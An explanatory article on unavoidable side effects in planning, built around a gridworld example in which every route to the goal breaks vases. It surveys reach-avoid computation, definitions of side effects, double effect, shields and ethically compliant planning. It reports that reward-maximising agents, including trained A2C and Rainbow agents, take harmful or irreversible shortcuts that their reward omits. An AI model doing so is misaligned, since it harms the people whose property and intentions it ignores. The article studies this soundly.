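# Unavoidable side effects in planning: when every route to the goal passes through forbidden states

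## Planning, value and forbidden states in a gridworld

Planning, in artificial intelligence and control engineering, is the computation of a way of acting that takes an agent from its present situation to a goal. The agent may be a robot, a vehicle or a piece of software, and whoever builds it usually wants more than arrival: a delivery robot should bring the parcel and leave the furniture intact. One way to express the extra wish is to mark certain situations as forbidden. Often some route to the goal stays clear of all of them, and the planner only has to find it. In the harder case no such route exists, so any agent certain to arrive will, at least some of the time, enter a situation that its designer wanted it to stay out of. The resulting effect is unavoidable. (Whether it also deserves the name "side effect", given that the task requires it, is in dispute.)

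Researchers have proposed different treatments of the case where every route to the goal passes through forbidden states. The agent may refuse to enter them and so never reach the goal. It may also incur a penalty for entering, enter while keeping the damage as small as possible, protect the options that remain afterwards, or ask someone before it moves. These treatments often recommend different actions in the same situation, but they share a mathematical model.

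### States, policies and values

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, transition probabilities, and rewards. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition. "Markov" means that neither depends on anything before the current state and action. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) illustrates the definition with a robot on a grid of six cells. When the robot tries to move east from one cell, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and stays where it was with probability 0.4.

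A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. Once the policy is fixed, only chance affects what happens from a given state, so each state has a definite expected total of future reward. The policy's value function assigns this total to each state.

Many authors discount later rewards before adding them up, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. This keeps the total finite when the agent goes on collecting rewards forever. It also makes the agent favour nearer rewards, which can change how it treats forbidden states. In *Optimal Policy and Bellman Optimality Equation*, a lecture from a reinforcement learning course, Zhao solves a five-by-five grid in which entering a forbidden cell gives a reward of −1 and reaching the target gives +1. At γ = 0.9 the best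 policy passes through forbidden cells. At γ = 0.5 it avoids them all, and at γ = 0 it no longer reaches the target. The cells are the same in each case, but a lower γ makes a distant target worth less relative to an immediate penalty.

Values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. For the best achievable values the condition includes a choice of action:

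V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The unknown V appears on both sides of the equation, so value iteration solves for it by repeated substitution. It starts with a guess, evaluates the right-hand side using that guess, and uses the result as the next guess. As Zhao explains, a discount factor below 1 guarantees exactly one solution, and the iteration converges to it exponentially fast from any starting guess. Without discounting, this guarantee no longer holds, which matters for the example below.

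### The crossing example

A gridworld is an MDP on a board of cells. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a suite of them for testing for safety problems in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent occupies one cell and can move to any of the four adjacent cells that isn't blocked. It loses 1 point per time step and gains 50 on entering the goal.

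The crossing example is a smaller grid in the same style, with three rows and five columns. The agent starts in the middle row of column 1, and its goal is the middle row of column 5. Between them, column 3 has one vase in its top cell, three in its middle cell, and a wall in its bottom cell. Entering a cell breaks any vases in it. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 20 and ends the episode. The agent may also stay put for a reward of 0. There is no discounting, and every move succeeds.

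In this grid, a state must record more than the agent's position, although position is enough in many textbook grids. Zhao counts nine states for a grid of nine cells in *Basic Concepts*, an earlier lecture from the same course. That works because his forbidden cells carry the same penalty at every entry, whereas a vase breaks only once. If the agent enters the top cell of column 3, backs out and enters again, the second entry breaks nothing, though the position and the action are the same as before. A model that recorded only position could not describe this difference without using earlier moves, which the Markov restriction rules out. It also could not distinguish an agent at the goal that has broken one vase from one that has broken three.

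The state has to record the agent's cell, whether the top vase is whole, and whether the three middle vases are whole (one entry covers all three because they break together). Fourteen open cells times four vase conditions makes 56 combinations. Four of these are impossible because the agent is in a vase cell whose vases are still whole, which leaves 52. The agent can reach 46 of them from the start. The other six are those with the agent in column 4 or 5 and every vase whole.

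*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) makes the same repair for the same reason. It notes that if a controller may continue after visiting a state it should have avoided, the model needs an extra yes-or-no variable to record the visit, but not if the process stops there. In the crossing example the agent continues, and the condition of the vases records the visit.

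### The values, computed backwards

Value iteration starts with every value at 0. In the first round, the cells next to the goal receive 19, which is 20 for arriving minus 1 for the step. In the second round, their neighbours receive 18, and so on outwards. The start cell receives its final value in the fourth round. Since the reward does not depend on the vases, neither do the values, so one number per cell covers all 52 states.

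| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 15 | 16 | 17 (one vase) | 18 | 19 |
| Middle row | 16 (start) | 17 | 18 (three vases) | 19 | goal |
| Bottom row | 15 | 16 | wall | 18 | 19 |

From the start, then, the agent has these courses open to it, leaving aside detours:

| Course | Steps | Vases broken | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle crossing | 4 | 3 | 20 − 4 = 16 |
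| Top crossing | 6 | 1 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises this reward walks straight through the middle and breaks three vases to save two steps. The reward function has no term for vases, so the middle crossing is optimal, and the agent takes it without any malfunction or failure of learning. From the top cell of column 1 or column 2, the two crossings are equally long, so the program's tie-breaking rule determines whether the agent breaks one vase or three.

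Discounting would put the careful route further behind. At γ = 0.9 the middle crossing is worth about 11.1 and the top crossing about 7.1, so the gap doubles from 2 to 4, even though the route lengths and the number of vases are unchanged. This is a good reason to leave discounting out of an example about harm.

Leaving out discounting also causes problems, because the Bellman equation then has many solutions. Suppose every cell except the goal has the value 100. Staying put yields 0 now and 100 afterwards, while moving yields at most 99. The maximum is 100, so the equation holds, even though no policy can collect more than 19 from any cell. With γ = 0.9, these values would not satisfy the equation, since staying put would give only 90. Without discounting, the correct solution is the smallest one that is nowhere negative, which value iteration finds when it starts from 0. Even with the correct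 values, an agent can choose badly between tied actions. At the start, "stay for one step and then go" is worth exactly as much as "go", so an agent that always broke this tie by staying would never leave.

### A test for unavoidability

A forbidden state is one that the agent should stay out of, whether or not the reward function includes a term for it. In the crossing example, the agent is in a forbidden state when it stands in the top or middle cell of column 3. A violation is an entry into a forbidden state. Violations can be counted equally or weighted by how bad they are, and here the natural weight is the number of vases. No sensible route enters either cell twice, so it doesn't matter whether a second entry would count. The agent can still enter a forbidden state, whereas a wall would remove that option from the model. Zhao distinguishes forbidden areas that the agent can enter at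 a penalty from areas it cannot enter at all, and calls the enterable kind more general and challenging.

It is easy to see that every route across this grid breaks something, but for larger models we need to compute p(s), the largest probability, over all policies, of reaching the goal from state s without entering a forbidden state on the way. Kwiatkowska and colleagues pose this query for their six-cell robot, with hazards as the forbidden states, in a formal language for stating properties of an MDP. Engineers call this a reach-avoid problem.

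The computation is a Bellman equation without rewards:

- p(s) = 1 if s is the goal;
- p(s) = 0 if s is forbidden;
- otherwise p(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) p(s′).

*Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ashok, Brázdil and colleagues, 2018) describes the iteration for the general problem, which has a goal state and a sink that the agent cannot leave. Here, forbidden states replace the sink. The iteration starts with a value of 1 for the goal and 0 for every other state, then repeatedly applies the equation to every state. The values never decrease, and they converge to p. Replacing the goal with any other state gives the reachability of that state instead.

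Suppose that some policy is certain to reach the goal from s. A violation is then unavoidable from s if p(s) is less than 1, and avoidable if p(s) equals 1. This equivalence holds because some policy always attains the maximum, p(s). As Ashok and colleagues note, that policy can be one that picks a single action in each state, with no memory and no randomness. If policies could only approach p(s), then p(s) = 1 would not guarantee that any of them was certain to avoid a violation.

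In the crossing example, the first round of the iteration gives 1 to the cell left of the goal and to the cells above and below the goal. The second round gives 1 to the remaining two cells of column 4. After that nothing changes, because every path further left runs into column 3, where two cells are fixed at 0 and the other is a wall. The six cells on the left, including the start, therefore stay at 0. So p(start) = 0, and some breakage is unavoidable. This value is the same whether the agent would break one vase or three, so preferring the top crossing to the middle one requires a separate criterion.

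The iteration has to start from below. If it starts with 1 everywhere except in the forbidden states, the six cells on the left keep the value 1, because the agent can always stay put, which makes each cell's new value equal to its old one. Any common number between 0 and 1 on those six cells satisfies the equation. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) states the general condition: the solution is unique if the MDP has no end components, which are sets of states in which the agent can remain forever. The value 1 is wrong for this problem, but it would be correct if the agent only had to keep out of forbidden states indefinitely, which it can do by never moving. A guarantee of avoidance is therefore worth little unless it also requires the agent to reach the goal.

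The choice of method does not matter on a grid of this size. For large models, *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that linear programming computes such maximum probabilities in time polynomial in the model's size, and that value iteration can need exponentially many rounds in the worst case but is often faster in practice.

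### Removing the wall, adding a slip

Removing the wall at the bottom of column 3 opens a six-step route along the bottom row with no vase on it. In the iteration, the new cell receives 1 in the third round and the start receives 1 in the sixth. So p(start) = 1, and the violation is now avoidable. The agent that maximises the original reward still breaks three vases, because the middle crossing is worth 16 and the harmless route is worth 14.

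A deadline can also make a side effect unavoidable. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) uses the probability of reaching the target before the avoid set within a fixed period. On the grid without the wall, an agent needs at least six steps to reach the goal without doing harm, because every shorter route goes through the middle cell. With a limit of five steps, it cannot reach the goal harmlessly. Whether a side effect is unavoidable therefore depends on the goal, the list of forbidden states and any time limit.

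So far p has been either 0 or 1. Now suppose the wall is still absent, but every move to the right has a one in ten chance of carrying the agent up instead (in the top row it then stays where it was). Most slips along the bottom route only delay the agent. From columns 1 and 2 it slides into the middle row, steps back down and tries again. But in column 3 a slip lands it among the three vases. The bottom cell there has the value 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so p(start) is also 0.9. The iteration now approaches its answer without ever reaching it. For instance, the value of the cell left of the goal goes from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 and on towards 1.

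A policy certain to reach the goal still exists, because an agent that slides into the vases can keep walking. But every such policy has at least a 0.1 probability of breaking something, and the bottom route achieves that minimum. With three such risky moves in a row, the minimum would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. Unavoidability is now a matter of degree, measured by 1 − p(start). If the wall is put back, p(start) returns to 0 whether or not the agent can slip.

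The definition assumes that some policy is certain to reach the goal, but there may be none. If entering a vase cell also disables the agent, each vase cell is a dead end, a state from which the goal can no longer be reached. On the slippery grid, the best policy then arrives with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) studies problems like this, where any policy may end in catastrophe. Earlier methods considered only the policies that make arrival as likely as possible, which Otsubo argues can be overly conservative. He instead accepts any failure probability up to a chosen limit and minimises cost within it. In such problems, "unavoidable under every policy certain to arrive" is vacuous because no such policy exists, but p is still well defined and is still the number to use.

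A limit on the probability of violation, however, changes the kind of policy the agent needs. Omidi and colleagues show this with three states: a start, a goal and a state to avoid. At the start, the agent can wait or make an attempt. An attempt leaves it at the start with probability 0.9. If it does leave, it goes to the avoid state with probability β and to the goal otherwise. Suppose β is 0.1 and the designer tolerates a violation probability of 0.09. A policy that makes an attempt with the same positive probability at each visit will eventually leave the start, and it will reach the avoid state with probability 0.1, which exceeds the limit. Among policies that treat every visit alike, only waiting forever stays within the limit, and it never reaches the goal. But an agent can randomize once, before it begins, committing with probability 0.9 to keep attempting until it leaves the start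 and otherwise waiting forever. It then violates with probability 0.09 and reaches the goal with probability 0.81.

One may not want to deploy a policy of that kind. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2023), in *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning*, also use the term "forbidden states" and cap the probability of reaching them, but they require deterministic policies that respect the cap from every state. They call this class of problem hard and offer a partial solution and a heuristic.

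### Harm from learning, from omission and from the layout

The crossing example separates three questions that people often treat as one: whether the agent will do harm while it is still learning, whether it will do harm because its reward leaves something out, and whether any policy reaches the goal without harm. In this example, we can change the answer to one question without changing the answers to the others.

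An agent can cause harm while learning because it does not yet know its environment. If it does not know what lies in column 3, it may have to walk in to find out, and it may break vases even if its reward function heavily penalizes breaking them and a clean route exists. Leike and colleagues isolate this problem in a grid where a robot must cross an island to its goal without touching the water, which would destroy it. The robot receives its distance from the nearest water as extra information at every step, and it must keep that distance above zero during training too. A planner with a complete model of the environment does not face this problem, because it can compute every number given above before the agent moves.

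An agent that knows everything about its environment can still cause harm that its reward omits. Leike and colleagues represent this problem with a reward that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that measures what its designers want. In their grid for side effects, a box sits in a passage between the agent and the goal. Pushing the box down is the shorter way but leaves it in a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it. Pushing it to the right takes more steps but is reversible. The reward has no term for the box, while the performance function deducts 10 for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a continuous wall. The researchers trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on the grid. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) reports that both learned to make the irreversible move, as one should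 expect, since neither could detect the deduction.

The box example also shows that p depends on which states are forbidden, even when the grid and goal stay the same. The box blocks the passage, so the agent has to move it. If the forbidden states are those with the box in a corner, p is 1 and the agent only needs a reason to take the longer way. If they are all the states with the box out of its original place, p is 0.

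Harm that no policy can avoid is a property of the layout, and better knowledge or a better reward will not remove it. The equation for p contains no rewards, so no change to the reward function can raise p(start) on the walled grid above 0. Suppose the agent loses one point per broken vase. Without the wall, the middle and top crossings both fall to 13 and the bottom route stays at 14, so the agent takes the bottom route and breaks nothing. With the wall, the same penalty leaves the two crossings tied at 13. A larger penalty can make the agent prefer the top crossing, and a very large one can keep it from setting out, but no penalty can get it to the goal without breaking a vase, because every route there breaks at least one.

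## Whether an unavoidable effect is a side effect

On the walled grid, an agent must break at least one vase to reach the goal. Authors differ on whether this breakage is a side effect, because the term covers it only in its broad sense.

In the narrow sense, side effects are unnecessary disruptions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with two examples in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Left to itself, an agent that has to get from A to B as quickly as possible will break a vase standing on the shortest path, and an agent that has to make an omelette will break eggs. Both effects are irreversible, but the first agent can avoid the vase by taking slightly longer, whereas the second can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. The researchers want a method that discourages breaking the vase but allows breaking the eggs.

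In the broad sense, a side effect is any undesired effect that comes on top of the intended ones, whether or not the agent could have prevented it. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians when it drives through puddles. If every road to the destination has puddles, they call the splashing an unavoidable negative side effect. They add that users may accept such a system once they know about the effect and see that nothing can prevent it. (In a survey that Saisubramanian (2021), in *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, describes, users were willing to tolerate mild to moderate effects.)

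*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines "unavoidable" in a way that agrees with the test p(start) = 1 on the grids above. The two differ when no policy can complete the task, because the paper's definition then makes every effect unavoidable.

There are other definitions. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022), for instance, defines side effects by how they affect the agency of others. But the narrow and broad senses are the ones that differ on the vase.

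### What the choice of word decides

In the broad sense, the side effect is three vases for the middle crossing and one for the top crossing. The narrow sense counts only the harm beyond that of the least harmful route, so the figures are two and zero.

The narrow figures have to come from comparing totals, because no particular vase has to break. The agent can spare the top vase by taking the middle crossing, or the middle vases by taking the top crossing, but every route breaks at least one vase. Comparing totals is easy when all the harm consists of broken vases. If the middle cell held a sleeping cat instead, someone would have to decide how harming the cat compares with breaking a vase before they could identify the least harmful route.

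Both counts put the crossings in the same order, since they differ by exactly one vase on each. They disagree about whether the agent should go at all. Suppose each counted vase costs 20 points. On the broad count, the top crossing is worth 14 − 20 = −6, which is worse than the 0 for staying put, so the agent stays. On the narrow count, the top crossing keeps its full 14 points and the agent sets out. It would do so at any price per vase, because the narrow count never charges for the vase that has to break. (This assumes that an agent that stays put gets no credit for the vase it saves. With that credit, the two counts would lead to the same choices.)

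The narrow count is therefore better for judging how carefully an agent has carried out a task that someone has already decided on. An agent that takes the top crossing has done as well as the grid allows. The broad count is better for deciding whether to send the agent, because the owner loses a vase either way and may not think the errand is worth it.

The broad count also shows when changing the room would be worthwhile. Saisubramanian and colleagues use the term environment shaping for modest changes a human makes to the agent's surroundings so that its usual behaviour does less harm. They note that shaping can eliminate unavoidable effects, which an agent cannot do by learning about them. In the crossing example, someone could move the top vase out of the way before the agent starts. This would reduce the harm of the top crossing from one vase to zero on the broad count. The narrow count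 is zero before and after, so on that count moving the vase appears to achieve nothing.

Researchers who define side effects narrowly often measure them broadly. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty for every departure from a comparison state, including the eggs broken to make an omelette, and rely on the reward for the omelette being large enough to cover it. In SafeLife, a set of test environments based on Conway's Game of Life, the agent has to build patterns of cells and should ideally leave the existing green ones alone. In the handbook entry *Negative side effects*, Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues expect low side effects in SafeLife only from agents that minimise changes their goals do not require. But according to *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021), the SafeLife score compares the green cells with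 what they would have been if the agent had never existed. It makes no allowance for green cells the agent had to destroy because they blocked its way.

The handbook entry also objects that when designers add side effects to the agent's objective, the effects become part of the specification and are no longer side effects in the original sense. This is a fair point about the word but a poor reason to stop counting these effects, because breaking a vase does the same damage whether or not the objective penalizes it.

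### Seven properties

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify negative side effects by seven properties. The last column below applies them to the vases on the walled grid.

| Property | Possible values | Vases on the walled grid |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | From mild to safety-critical | Mild, for most owners |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Irreversible |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Unavoidable |
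| Frequency | Common or rare | Common: every crossing breaks some |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | Deterministic |
| Observability | Full, partial or unobserved | Full: the state records them |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | Does not prevent it |

Observing an effect is different from recognising it as harmful. A robot may detect that it has scratched a wall without having any information that scratches are bad. The agent in the crossing example is in the same position.

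The same researchers are inconsistent about how many existing methods can deal with unavoidable effects. Their 2021 article compares ten methods and marks only two as limited to avoidable effects, but their 2022 paper describes seven of the ten as aimed at avoidable effects. Both descriptions are probably defensible, because a method that subtracts a penalty for harm will produce some policy even when harm is unavoidable, though its designers may have had only avoidable harm in mind.

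Burden and colleagues propose a different classification, which they illustrate with a crop-spraying drone. An effect may block the agent's own task, as when the drone damages itself and can no longer fly. It may be irreversible, as when the drone sprays a person. It may have no bearing on the agent's reward. Or the agent may use up more of a shared resource than its task needs. One effect can have several of these properties. The middle crossing, for example, is irreversible and doesn't affect the reward. The classification does not include avoidability, so it does not distinguish the vase that has to break from the two that don't.

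### Necessary for what?

The narrow sense depends on the word "necessary", which has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the goal, the acceptable cost and the required chance of success.

Whether an effect is necessary depends partly on how the goal is described, and a narrow enough description can make almost any harm necessary. In the vase example of Krakovna and colleagues, the objective is to reach B "as quickly as possible". Read literally, that makes breaking the vase necessary, because the vase is on the shortest path. They call it unnecessary because they take the real goal to be reaching B and treat speed as negotiable. An owner would surely want that, but the stated objective does not settle it. In the crossing example, breaking all three vases is necessary with a five-step deadline, but only one has to be broken if the deadline is six steps. Similarly, breaking eggs is necessary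 to make an omelette but not to make breakfast.

A similar problem arises when harm can be avoided only by a long detour. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. They suggest that if going around the rug takes ten times as long, the user may prefer a dirty rug. The dirt is still avoidable by their definition, which sets no limit on the length of the detour, but many people would say that the robot had to cross the rug.

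They also give an algorithm that measures how much the agent loses by avoiding the side effect. It computes the best value the agent can achieve on its task, disables every action that causes the side effect, computes the best value again, and returns the difference. In the crossing example, the difference is 16 − 14 = 2 without the wall. With the wall, the agent needs the harmful moves to reach the goal, so the algorithm returns infinity. People often call an effect necessary when avoiding it would mean giving up more than they are willing to. How much that is depends on the person, so you can tell from the layout and goal alone that an effect is necessary only when the result is infinite.

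How much risk is necessary also depends on how reliably the agent has to reach the goal. On the slippery grid without the wall, a policy that is certain to arrive has at least a 0.1 probability of breaking something. If a 0.5 probability of arriving is enough, the agent can toss a coin and set out only on heads, which halves the risk to 0.05.

An example in Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence involves all three questions. The section *Social Impact* defines a side effect as something unintended that results from an agent's action. It says that a delivery robot should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats, but that running over ants may be unavoidable if it delivers outside. Running over ants is unavoidable if the robot has to drive the parcel to the door, but not if the recipient can come and collect it. A robot that swept the path ahead of its wheels would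 kill fewer ants, but it might take all day and could hardly be certain of killing none. Even if the robot can't avoid running over some ants, it may be able to steer around a nest.

But avoidability alone does not explain why running over ants is acceptable and running over cats is not. A cat may also run under the wheels, so a robot that must be certain of harming no cat may have to stay indoors too. If every route to a house involved running over a cat, most owners would cancel the delivery rather than call the cat's death necessary. People readily accept that harming ants is unavoidable partly because they don't care much about ants.

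### Means and by-products

The philosophical doctrine of double effect holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of two bomber pilots. One bombs civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The other bombs a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. Supporters of the doctrine condemn the first and may excuse the second, even if both kill the same number of people.

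In this tradition, a harm can be unavoidable and still be a side effect, which agrees with the broad sense. But the doctrine also has a condition close to the narrow sense. In one traditional formulation, an agent who could achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so. The encyclopedia also credits the philosopher Michael Walzer with a convincing argument that agents must accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce the harm they foresee. An agent that breaks three vases to save two steps does not meet that requirement.

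*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) proposes a computable, counterfactual test for whether a harm is a means or a side effect. The test removes the things involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still follows. If it does, the harm is a side effect; if not, it is a means. The paper applies this test to two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from two people and onto a track where it kills one. In the other, the bystander pushes someone in front of the trolley to stop it. The program classifies the diversion as permissible and the push as impermissible, and the two cases differ only in whether the harm is a means.

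A test that removes whole objects can give the wrong answer. Suppose a robot cracks one egg while delivering a tray of them. Without the eggs there would be no delivery, so under this test the crack is a means to the delivery. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition becomes unintuitive when the harm and the result involve the same objects.

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, delete the harmful effect but keep the object. They rerun the plan without that effect, skipping any action that has become impossible, and check whether the goal still holds at the end. This gives the right answer in the tray example, because the robot would still have delivered the tray if the egg had not cracked. When several actions produce the same effect, the test must cover every combination of deletions. For example, if a plan lights a room with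 both a lamp and a candle, deleting either light alone leaves the room lit. As a result, checking a plan for harmful means is co-NP-complete, so no efficient method is known.

In the crossing example, the only effect to delete is the breaking of vases. If the three middle vases survived the agent's entry, the agent would still walk through the cell and reach the goal in four steps, so their breaking is a by-product. The same is true of the single vase on the top route. In the omelette example, breaking the eggs is a means, because if they stayed whole when the cook cracked them, there would be nothing to pour into the pan.

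We cannot tell from the omelette example whether we tolerate the broken eggs because breaking them is necessary or because it is a means, since it is both. Other cases have only one of these properties. Either the one vase on the top crossing breaks or others break in its place, but breaking it does not help the agent arrive. A cook who cracks fresh eggs when a bowl of beaten egg is already on the counter uses a means that is unnecessary.

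The result of the deletion test also depends on how the model is written. In the grid from Leike and colleagues where a box blocks the passage, suppose a single push action has two effects: it moves the agent and it moves the box. Deleting the second effect leaves the first in place, so the agent passes through a box that never moved. The test therefore counts the box's displacement as a by-product, although it is natural to call it the agent's means of getting through. If pushing and stepping forward are instead separate actions, and stepping forward requires an empty cell, the same deletion stops the agent and the displacement counts as a means. Philosophers call a similar difficulty the problem of closeness: some harms are so closely connected to the agent's means that it is hard to say whether they are part of those means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear resolution.

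The test also needs the agent's goals. An agent built to smash vases might take the same four steps through the middle, but breaking them would be its purpose. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that an agent's intentions can't be determined from its reward function alone. For decision processes, they suggest a state made up of separate variables and an explicit goal state, both of which the crossing example has.

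Lindner and colleagues formalise several moral principles for plans, which lets us compare those principles on the grid. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 20, each broken vase −1, and everything else 0, with every move morally neutral in itself.

| Principle | What a plan must satisfy | Middle crossing | Top crossing | Staying put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do no harm | Skipping some of its actions would not have prevented any of the final harm | Fails | Fails | Passes |
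| Asimov's rule | No other plan would have prevented any of the final harm | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| No instrumental harm | No harm is a means to the goal | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Double effect | No bad actions, aims or means, something good as a goal, and a positive final total | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable final state has a higher total | Fails | Passes | Fails |

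Asimov's rule forbids the top crossing because it applies to each harm separately, and the top vase would have survived if the agent had gone through the middle. Double effect permits both crossings because their final totals, 17 and 19, are positive. The formal version requires only that the total be positive and omits the traditional condition that the agent should keep the harm as small as it can.

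Govindarajulu and Bringsjord come closer to including that condition. Their informal version requires that the action be unavoidable and that the agent would prefer not to have to perform it. They omit this requirement from the formal version because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning. That leaves a threshold on net benefit, which both crossings can pass. Neither formal version therefore stops the agent from breaking three vases when breaking one would be enough.

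## Never entering a forbidden state

The strict answer to the crossing example is that the agent may not enter column 3, even though it then never reaches the goal. Defenders of this answer don't consider this a planning failure.

Part of their case is that a penalty cannot serve as a prohibition, because a large enough reward will outweigh it. An agent that loses 20 points per broken vase stays put, and an observer might conclude that it has a rule against breaking vases. But if someone raises the reward for arriving from 20 to 100, with the penalty unchanged, the top crossing is worth 100 − 6 − 20 = 74 and the agent sets out. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) raise two related objections to putting ethics into the reward function: small changes to the function can cause large changes in behaviour, and combining task and ethics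 requires an exchange rate between them that may not exist.

Refusing also helps the designer. If the agent accepts the penalty and crosses, the owner comes home to a broken vase and may never realise that the errand and the rules were incompatible. If it refuses, the designer can find this out before any vase is broken. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, count it as a benefit that their systems can fail to produce a policy, because this gives practitioners a reason to rethink their technical approach and ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution.

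### Deleting actions

The simplest implementation removes the forbidden states from the MDP before planning starts, along with every action that has any chance of entering one. An action that enters a forbidden state with probability 0.1 must be removed entirely, because deleting only that outcome and rescaling the others would give the planner a model in which it never happens. If these removals leave another state with no actions, that state must be removed too, along with every action that might lead to it. This continues backwards until nothing changes.

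On the walled grid, the agent's side of column 3 loses only the actions that move right from the top and middle cells of column 2. The agent can still move among six cells, but each move subtracts 1 from the value and staying put subtracts nothing. The best permitted policy therefore stays put, with a value of 0. If the deletions reached the starting state, the planner would have to report that no permitted policy exists.

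### Shields

A shield applies the same restriction while the agent is running, and it works even if nobody has checked the agent's policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build one. The designer writes the rules in a formal language and supplies a coarse model of how the environment can behave. A program combines them into a game in which the agent responds to each move by the environment. It then computes the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid breaking the rules forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to keep the agent in that region. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions, while a post-posed shield replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe.

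Their example of a water tank shows why the shield has to look ahead. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at up to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the controller might be unable to close it before the tank overflows.

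By construction, every state in the winning region has at least one action that keeps the agent inside the region, so this kind of shield always permits at least one action. This guarantee holds only if the agent starts inside the region and the environment behaves as the model allows. If the starting state lies outside the region, no such shield exists.

Many other shields lack this guarantee. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most shielding techniques give the agent no guidance in some states, because no action there satisfies all the rules. They therefore check before deployment that the shield will always have a permitted action to offer. If the check fails, someone has to change the system. They also give a reason to use a shield. Their simulated robot, trained to navigate among obstacles without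 one, reached its target 98.1% of the time but still collided in 1.2% of cases.

### Keeping the way back open

A designer can forbid the agent to cut off its own return instead of listing forbidden states. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, do this for agents exploring an environment they do not fully know, such as a robot helicopter learning to fly. Someone may recall the agent at any moment, and a policy is δ-safe if the agent can then get back to its home state with probability at least δ. Moldovan and Abbeel do not require certainty, because in most environments there is a small chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system.

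Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard when the agent is uncertain about its environment, so no efficient general method is known. Moldovan and Abbeel replace the constraint with a stricter one that is practical to compute. They first compute the policy most likely to bring the agent home, using a cautious estimate of that probability, and then choose the best exploration policy that keeps the probability high enough. Any policy this method finds is safe, but it considers only some of the safe policies, so it may find none even when one exists.

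In the crossing example, the home state must include the condition of the vases. If it were only the starting cell, the agent could break three vases, walk back from column 4, and count as having returned. With the vases included, no policy that crosses is safe at δ = 1, and the agent stays put.

When δ is below 1, an agent can satisfy the constraint by waiting before it enters a forbidden state, because the formula averages over the random recall time. Suppose δ is 0.8, the recall comes with probability 0.1 at each step, and the agent waits at the start for fourteen steps before walking through the middle. It enters the vase cell at step 16, and the probability that the recall has come before then is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.81. The policy is therefore δ-safe, although an agent that isn't recalled in time breaks all three vases. Even if rewards shrink by a tenth with each step, this policy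 is worth about 2.5, more than staying put. Averaging over recall times may be reasonable for a helicopter on a test flight, but the constraint prohibits breaking vases only at δ = 1.

### Ethically compliant systems

Svegliato and colleagues give the strict view its most general form. Their ethically compliant autonomous system has three separate parts. The decision-making model, here an MDP, describes the task and contains no ethics. The ethical context holds the information needed to judge behaviour, such as a list of forbidden states. The moral principle is a function that takes a whole policy and classifies it as moral or immoral. The system then looks for the policy π with the highest value among those that pass:

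maximise V^π subject to ρ(π)

where ρ is the moral principle. The reward can rank the policies that pass, but it can't rescue one that fails.

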